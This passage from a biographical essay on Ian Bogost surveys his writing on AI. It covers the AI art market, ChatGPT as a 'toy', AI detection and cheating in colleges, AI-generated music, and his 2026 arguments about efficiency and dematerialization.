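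Bogost appears to have said little else about catastrophe or extinction. In the 2015 essay, he wrote that computing becomes a matter of "religious fervor" when people believe they can simulate thought and bring about the singularity, a predicted time when machine intelligence transforms or overtakes humanity. He was sceptical of that prediction, but he didn't extend his scepticism to other ways that AI might do great harm.

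The subject came up again in 2026, when Nick Dirks, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, interviewed him in public and raised the question of whether superintelligent machines would take over from humans. *Focusing on “the Experience of Doing Things”* (Fetty, 2026) reports that Bogost talked about representation instead. He said a language model's output is still a "take on the world" and will color how people experience the world. When he later asked "Will the AI take over?" himself, he was discussing AI-generated music and what it might do to culture. Neither remark amounts to a position on human extinction.

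He has been much more willing to discuss ordinary harms. *Technology and the fragility of human dignity* (Shelley, 2017) describes an Atlantic essay from early 2017 in which he used the automatic toilet as an example. The toilet spares people from touching a handle but flushes at the wrong moment, and the remedy is another, smarter sensor. Bogost feared that people would end up working for their machines.

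In the Harvard talk, his examples of technology's downsides included fake news, data breaches, bitcoin mines and courtrooms operated by AI. He spent most of the talk on self-driving cars, using the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that a technology pushed to its extreme reverses into something else. If nobody owned or drove a car, governments might lease the roads to manufacturers, and parking garages might become housing. Rural areas might become inaccessible, and inequality might grow. According to the Berkman Klein Center's notes, he didn't mind whether these predictions came true. He wanted people to think about a technology's effects once everyone has adopted it, as well as its initial effects.

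### The market for AI art

On March 6, 2019, The Atlantic published Bogost's piece on the market for pictures made with AI, which were selling for high prices. He wrote that the rush had begun in earnest the previous October, according to the excerpt in Hot Air's *The AI art gold rush is here* (2019). That month, Christie's in New York sold *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy*, a print in the style of a nineteenth-century European portrait, for $432,500. The price was about 45 times the estimate, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie’s Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*.

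The program behind the portrait learned patterns from existing pictures and generated new ones. Bogost was at least as interested in the sale. Auction houses usually handle established work, but no gallery had ever shown this print. The winning bidder was anonymous and bid by telephone, which made some people suspicious because art auctions can be open to price manipulation. The sellers, a French collective called Obvious, had downloaded other people's algorithm and training pictures and made some tweaks.

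Pierre Fautrel, a member of the collective, replied that they were the ones who had decided to print the image on canvas, sign it with a mathematical formula and put it in a gold frame. Bogost found this defense familiar. Marcel Duchamp had turned a urinal into art a century earlier by putting it in a gallery, and Bogost quoted Andy Warhol's remark that "Art is what you can get away with." Fautrel's answer also fits Bogost's 2017 argument that behind anything called AI are people who made choices and a business that sells the result.

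The Easel, a digest of writing about art, found the article interesting but "at times hyperventilating". It accepted that AI images were probably art, but thought Bogost went too far in worrying that AI might "dominate" aesthetic trends, because software that works from existing pictures had not produced any new ideas.

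## Washington University and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

Bogost left his position at Georgia Tech in May 2021 and joined Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) on July 1. That August, during a dispute over masks at Georgia's public universities, he wrote on Twitter that the lack of COVID-19 requirements was "by no means the only reason I left GT" but "very much one of the reasons". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported the tweet.

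Georgia Tech had little freedom to set stricter rules. It belongs to the 26-school University System of Georgia, which followed guidance from Governor Brian Kemp and state health officials. The system encouraged vaccination but required neither vaccines nor masks. When Atlanta's mayor ordered people to wear masks indoors, Georgia Tech's president, Ángel Cabrera, replied that the order didn't apply to a state agency. The Augusta Press' *Mask Anxiety Returning to Georgia College Campuses, Now with Vaccine Controversy* reports that faculty pressure had changed the system's policy a year earlier. The system had made masks optional in summer 2020, then reversed itself after protests that included a petition from more than 800 Georgia Tech faculty members. For fall 2021, the system only encouraged unvaccinated people to wear masks and told most remote employees to start returning, in a memo that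 Eric Stirgus covered for the Atlanta paper. WashU, by contrast, required its students and employees to get vaccinated.

Bogost's other reasons concerned the humanities. In WashU's hiring announcement, *Noted media studies scholar and video game designer Ian Bogost to join*, he said he came from a technical institute but had trained in comparative literature, and was "thrilled to be coming home to those disciplines again". As an undergraduate he had felt he had to choose between the liberal arts and engineering, but he thought students no longer believed this. WashU was hiring people who worked across that divide, and its dean of Arts & Sciences had approved 14 faculty searches in digital and data-related fields that year. Joe Loewenstein, an English professor there, called Bogost "a moralist of design, intellectually restless, and wonderfully impatient".

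He arrived as a professor of both film and media studies and computer science and engineering, and as director of the Film and Media Studies program. In March 2023 he became the Barbara and David Thomas Distinguished Professor. WashU says the chair is part of an effort to encourage professorships that combine engineering with other fields. He still holds both professorships and the chair, but his directorship seems to have ended. WashU's engineering school still lists him as director on its page, but his own website and the New York Academy of Sciences' 2026 biography, *Ian Bogost, PhD*, don't mention the post.

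By 2026 Bogost had added a third faculty appointment, in the Sam Fox School, which teaches art, design and architecture. He had also joined the university's central administration as an assistant vice provost. According to his website, in that role he founded the Office of Public Scholarship, which he co-directs, and works on a university-wide effort called AI + Design.

### A toy, not a tool

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, at the end of November 2022. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text by predicting what is likely to come next. Bogost's essay *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think* appeared in The Atlantic on December 7. Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* gives the essay's subtitle as "Treat it like a toy, not a tool".

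Bogost's essay opens with a solemn warning, written by ChatGPT, that people are too enthusiastic about the program, that it doesn't understand language, and that its answers will probably be shallow. Bogost then discloses this and adds that passing off a chatbot's prose as one's own has already become "a tired trope". The blogger who wrote Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All* had read the first three paragraphs late at night and worried that Bogost was losing his touch as a writer.

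That reaction illustrates Bogost's argument that whether prose convinces people depends on where they read it. The same paragraphs might seem startling in a chat window, where a reader is amazed that a machine can write at all, and terrible in a magazine. In the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, he argues that a lot of writing persuades people "by virtue of position rather than meaning". A teacher accepts an essay because it exists and is competent, and a manager is content that the report came on time. If he was right, ChatGPT could do well at such tasks partly because people expected little of the writing.

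Bogost also saw a use for large language models, which he called "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones". An epistemological instrument, such as a thermometer, helps people find out what is true. Bogost compared a language model to a strange synthesizer whose buttons sample information, style and meaning from existing text, so that a person can "play text" as a musician plays notes. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted the passage on his blog a year later. The comparison suits Bogost, who had already made a program that produced lists from random Wikipedia titles. It also explains the word "toy" in the subtitle, which a game designer has no reason to consider an insult. The title of his next essay on the subject, "Generative Art Is Stupid" (January 2023), is also partly praise.

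At least one scholar, David Gunkel, mistook the machine's opening for Bogost's own opinion. In *Does Writing have a Future?*, he quotes it several times as an example of logocentrism, the belief that words get their meaning from a mind and a world behind them. Drawing on Roland Barthes and Jacques Derrida, whose followers had taught Bogost, Gunkel replies that readers make the meaning of a text, so a machine's text can be meaningful too. His mistake is rather good evidence for this reply, because he found a view worth answering in sentences that no person had composed. The evidence for Bogost is mixed. The Atlantic's name and his byline evidently lent the text authority, as his point about position would predict, but he had also expected it to look terrible in a magazine, and Gunkel thought it sounded reasonable.

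In July 2026 Bogost still cared more about how language models affect an audience than about whether they think. He told the New York Academy of Sciences that people misread Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. Fetty reports that Bogost thought Turing was asking whether a machine can act like something else "in a compelling way". By this standard, a spreadsheet imitates a paper ledger and a word processor imitates a typewriter. People can then ask whether a chatbot, like a game, is interesting and suits the occasion.

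Bogost's earlier remarks about what AI could do have dated badly. By late 2026 AI systems had solved long-open problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under a set of limits, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). In 2017 Bogost had called the AI of the day "nothing special", a fair description of a line sensor for tennis courts but plainly wrong for these systems. They also easily meet Isbell's condition that what an AI learns should take people some effort. In 2022 Bogost had said that answers weren't what made language models compelling, but a proof is an answer. Progress in mathematics doesn't settle his claims about use and culture, since companies can still profit from calling a simple filter AI, and teachers can still accept an essay because it is there. Better models may even make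 his point about position more pressing, because they make competent writing easier to produce.

### Chatbots in college

In spring 2023, a professor in the program Bogost directed came to him with a student's paper that software had rated "100 percent AI". Another professor got the same result for a different paper by the same student. Both asked Bogost what the result meant, and he didn't know. He opened *The First Year of AI College Ends in Ruin* (2023) with the case. Directing the program had brought him the story and made him one of the people who had to decide what to do about it.

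The rating came from Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection service inside the university's courseware. The company had added an AI detector the month before, and teachers couldn't opt out. It told Bogost that the rating meant a computer had generated every sentence, and that it was 98 percent certain of this. But its spokesperson said that grammar checkers and translation programs could set off the detector, and that some people "simply write very predictably". Turnitin drew no conclusion about misconduct and said the number should only help a teacher decide whether to look further.

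The student told Bogost that he had run his text through a grammar checker and asked ChatGPT to improve certain lines. If that is true, the rating was wrong. Even a correct percentage of machine-written sentences wouldn't show how a student used the software or whether the course allowed it. In 2015 Bogost had warned against treating a program's output as scripture. Turnitin gave teachers much the same warning about the ratings it sold them.

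Bogost talked to dozens of students and teachers, who meant very different things by "using AI." A politics student at Pomona College asked ChatGPT about his thesis, got the reply that it was bogus, argued back, and put the best counterarguments in his paper. Matthew Boedy, who taught English at the University of North Georgia, had a student who sometimes came to class in pajamas and then handed in a surprisingly good essay. The student admitted using ChatGPT to write the introduction and recommend sources. Boedy had no firm policy, so he discussed the material with the student and graded the conversation. An English teacher in Florida loved his job in September but by April had decided to leave it for software design.

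Bogost concluded that students and universities were in an arms race that would continue, and that technology would be "more powerful than official policy or deep reflection". This is surprisingly close to the fatalism he criticized in 2015, when he objected to people who treated the effects of software as inevitable. Some of his own interviews are evidence against his conclusion. Boedy found a fair way to grade by talking with the student, and Athena Aktipis, a psychology professor at Arizona State University, rebuilt her course around discussions and projects that students defined themselves. Her students said the class made them feel human. Bogost's better point is that redesigning courses is exhausting, and teachers may have to do it again each time the software changes.

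Two years later he was even more certain. *College Students Have Already Changed Forever*, published on August 17, 2025, is about the class of 2026, who had had access to AI since freshman year. By spring 2024, almost two-thirds of Harvard undergraduates were using it at least once a week. In a British survey of full-time undergraduates, 92 percent used AI in some way, and 40 percent agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject. Nearly one in five said they had tested this by using AI to complete their assignments. Bogost judged from these figures that the transformation was "just about complete", according to an excerpt on beSpacific.

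The figures show that nearly every student used AI, but not that it had changed them forever. The 92 percent would include the Pomona student arguing about his thesis and anyone who had ChatGPT write whole papers. The one in five is closer to what worries teachers. Still, the practical point doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Mark Carrigan (2025), in *Universities have already been transformed by generative AI*, welcomed the essay because he too thought many academics were preparing for a change that had already happened. He wanted universities to study and steer it. That November, The Chronicle Review asked 15 scholars and administrators, including Bogost, how generative AI had transformed higher education, and published their replies as *How AI Is Changing Higher Education* (2025).

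By then Bogost was worried about universities in general. He had spent months reporting on the Trump administration's cuts to research funding, and people he knew were losing their jobs. He also heard from students using AI to cheat in every class, and from faculty doing the same. In *The Accidental Winners of the War on Higher Ed* (January 2026), he wrote that the "safe distance" of a journalist who also happened to be a professor had collapsed.

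That essay describes visits in November 2025 to four wealthy liberal-arts colleges, Amherst, Davidson, Smith and Vassar. Most of it is about money and independence. Amherst took in about $3 million from all its federal research grants in 2024, while WashU received $731 million from the National Institutes of Health alone, so the government had far less to threaten Amherst with. These colleges have few or no graduate students and mainly teach undergraduates.

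Bogost thought people at the colleges were thinking harder about AI, though they had hardly brought it under control. At research universities, in his experience, students and faculty either wanted to keep AI out or embraced it as a professional tool, which left little room to work out a policy. Davidson has a strict honor code, but violations had risen because of AI. Yet Nina Worley, a student there, was avoiding AI until she knew what she was comfortable with. She and her roommates debated questions such as why it should be all right to let AI write an email. Small classes also help, since a student in a room with a professor and a handful of others can't easily pass the work to a chatbot.

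This is thin evidence that kinds of college differ. A Davidson professor had introduced Bogost to Worley and to the student-body president, and students a professor picks for a visiting journalist are likely to be thoughtful. Bogost was also comparing a short tour with 25 years of daily experience of research universities. The argument from class size is stronger because it doesn't depend on whom he met, although it implies that the remedy is expensive. Worley was less confident than Bogost, telling him, "I'm holding on for dear life."

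### Dematerialization and the efficiency loop

In summer 2025 the Velvet Sundown, a rock band whose music was generated by AI, drew more than 850,000 monthly listeners on Spotify. Bogost wrote about the band in an Atlantic essay, "Nobody Cares If Music Is Real Anymore". Fetty quotes his verdict that the songs were neither good nor bad and "more like nothing".

Bogost returned to the band in his 2026 conversation at the New York Academy of Sciences. Some people called the music fake, but he said it was real and traced its success to streaming services, which had already taught people to use music as background and "vanish into ambiance". Many listeners had therefore stopped caring who was playing. He had found something similar in colleges, where funding cuts and other troubles had worn down the profession before ChatGPT arrived, and in office writing that nobody read closely. This argument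 helps explain why people accept AI's work so readily, but it is much less useful for understanding who is harmed when they do, such as musicians whose songs now compete with generated ones for the same listeners.

*The Small Stuff: How to Lead a More Gratifying Life*, which came out in summer 2026, is about what people lose when they stop noticing the things around them. One cause, which Bogost calls "dematerialization", is that technology removes sensory contact with ordinary things. The automatic toilet he wrote about in 2017, which has no handle, is an early example. In *The Ketchup Effect*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Intelligent Machines, he argued that the joy of technology lies in small sensory pleasures and constraints, and that companies are wrong to aim for a life without friction. He had made a similar case for limits in *Play Anything*, but there he mainly told readers to pay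 attention to things. With dematerialization, he adds that attention isn't enough if designers have taken the thing away.

The conversation in New York ended with questions from an audience of scientists. Fetty reports that Bogost rejected the idea that AI is irrevocably damaging how young people learn and create. That is compatible with saying AI has changed them forever, though the 2025 headline may have given readers a different impression. He put more of the blame on a habit older than AI. People had got themselves stuck in an "efficiency loop", he said, and now had "efficiency machines" that helped keep them there. He thought they would be better off caring less about outcomes and more about "the experience of doing things".

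He applied this to his audience. Scientists could use AI to produce studies and papers as fast as possible, but he doubted that this was the best way forward, and said it would make them "just as guilty as the supposedly cheating students". The comparison fits some research better than others. A paper written to lengthen a list of publications is a lot like an essay written for a grade. But people want a cure or a proof for its own sake, and a patient doesn't mind if the scientist missed the experience of finding it. Bogost wanted people to leave themselves room for invention and thought while using AI.

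A few weeks later, he made the hopeful case in TIME. *Can AI Help Us Connect With the Real World?*, published on August 18, 2026, argues that although companies often design technology to capture people's attention, AI could help them look away from their screens. But a company that earns more the longer people use its product has little reason to send them outside. Zynga had a similar incentive to keep players tending their crops.

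The student with the "100 percent AI" papers had already tried something like this in 2023. He told Bogost that AI reduced his stress and said, "Sometimes I want to play basketball." ChatGPT got him away from his screen, but it also spared him some of the work of writing, the kind of experience Bogost was telling scientists in 2026 not to skip.
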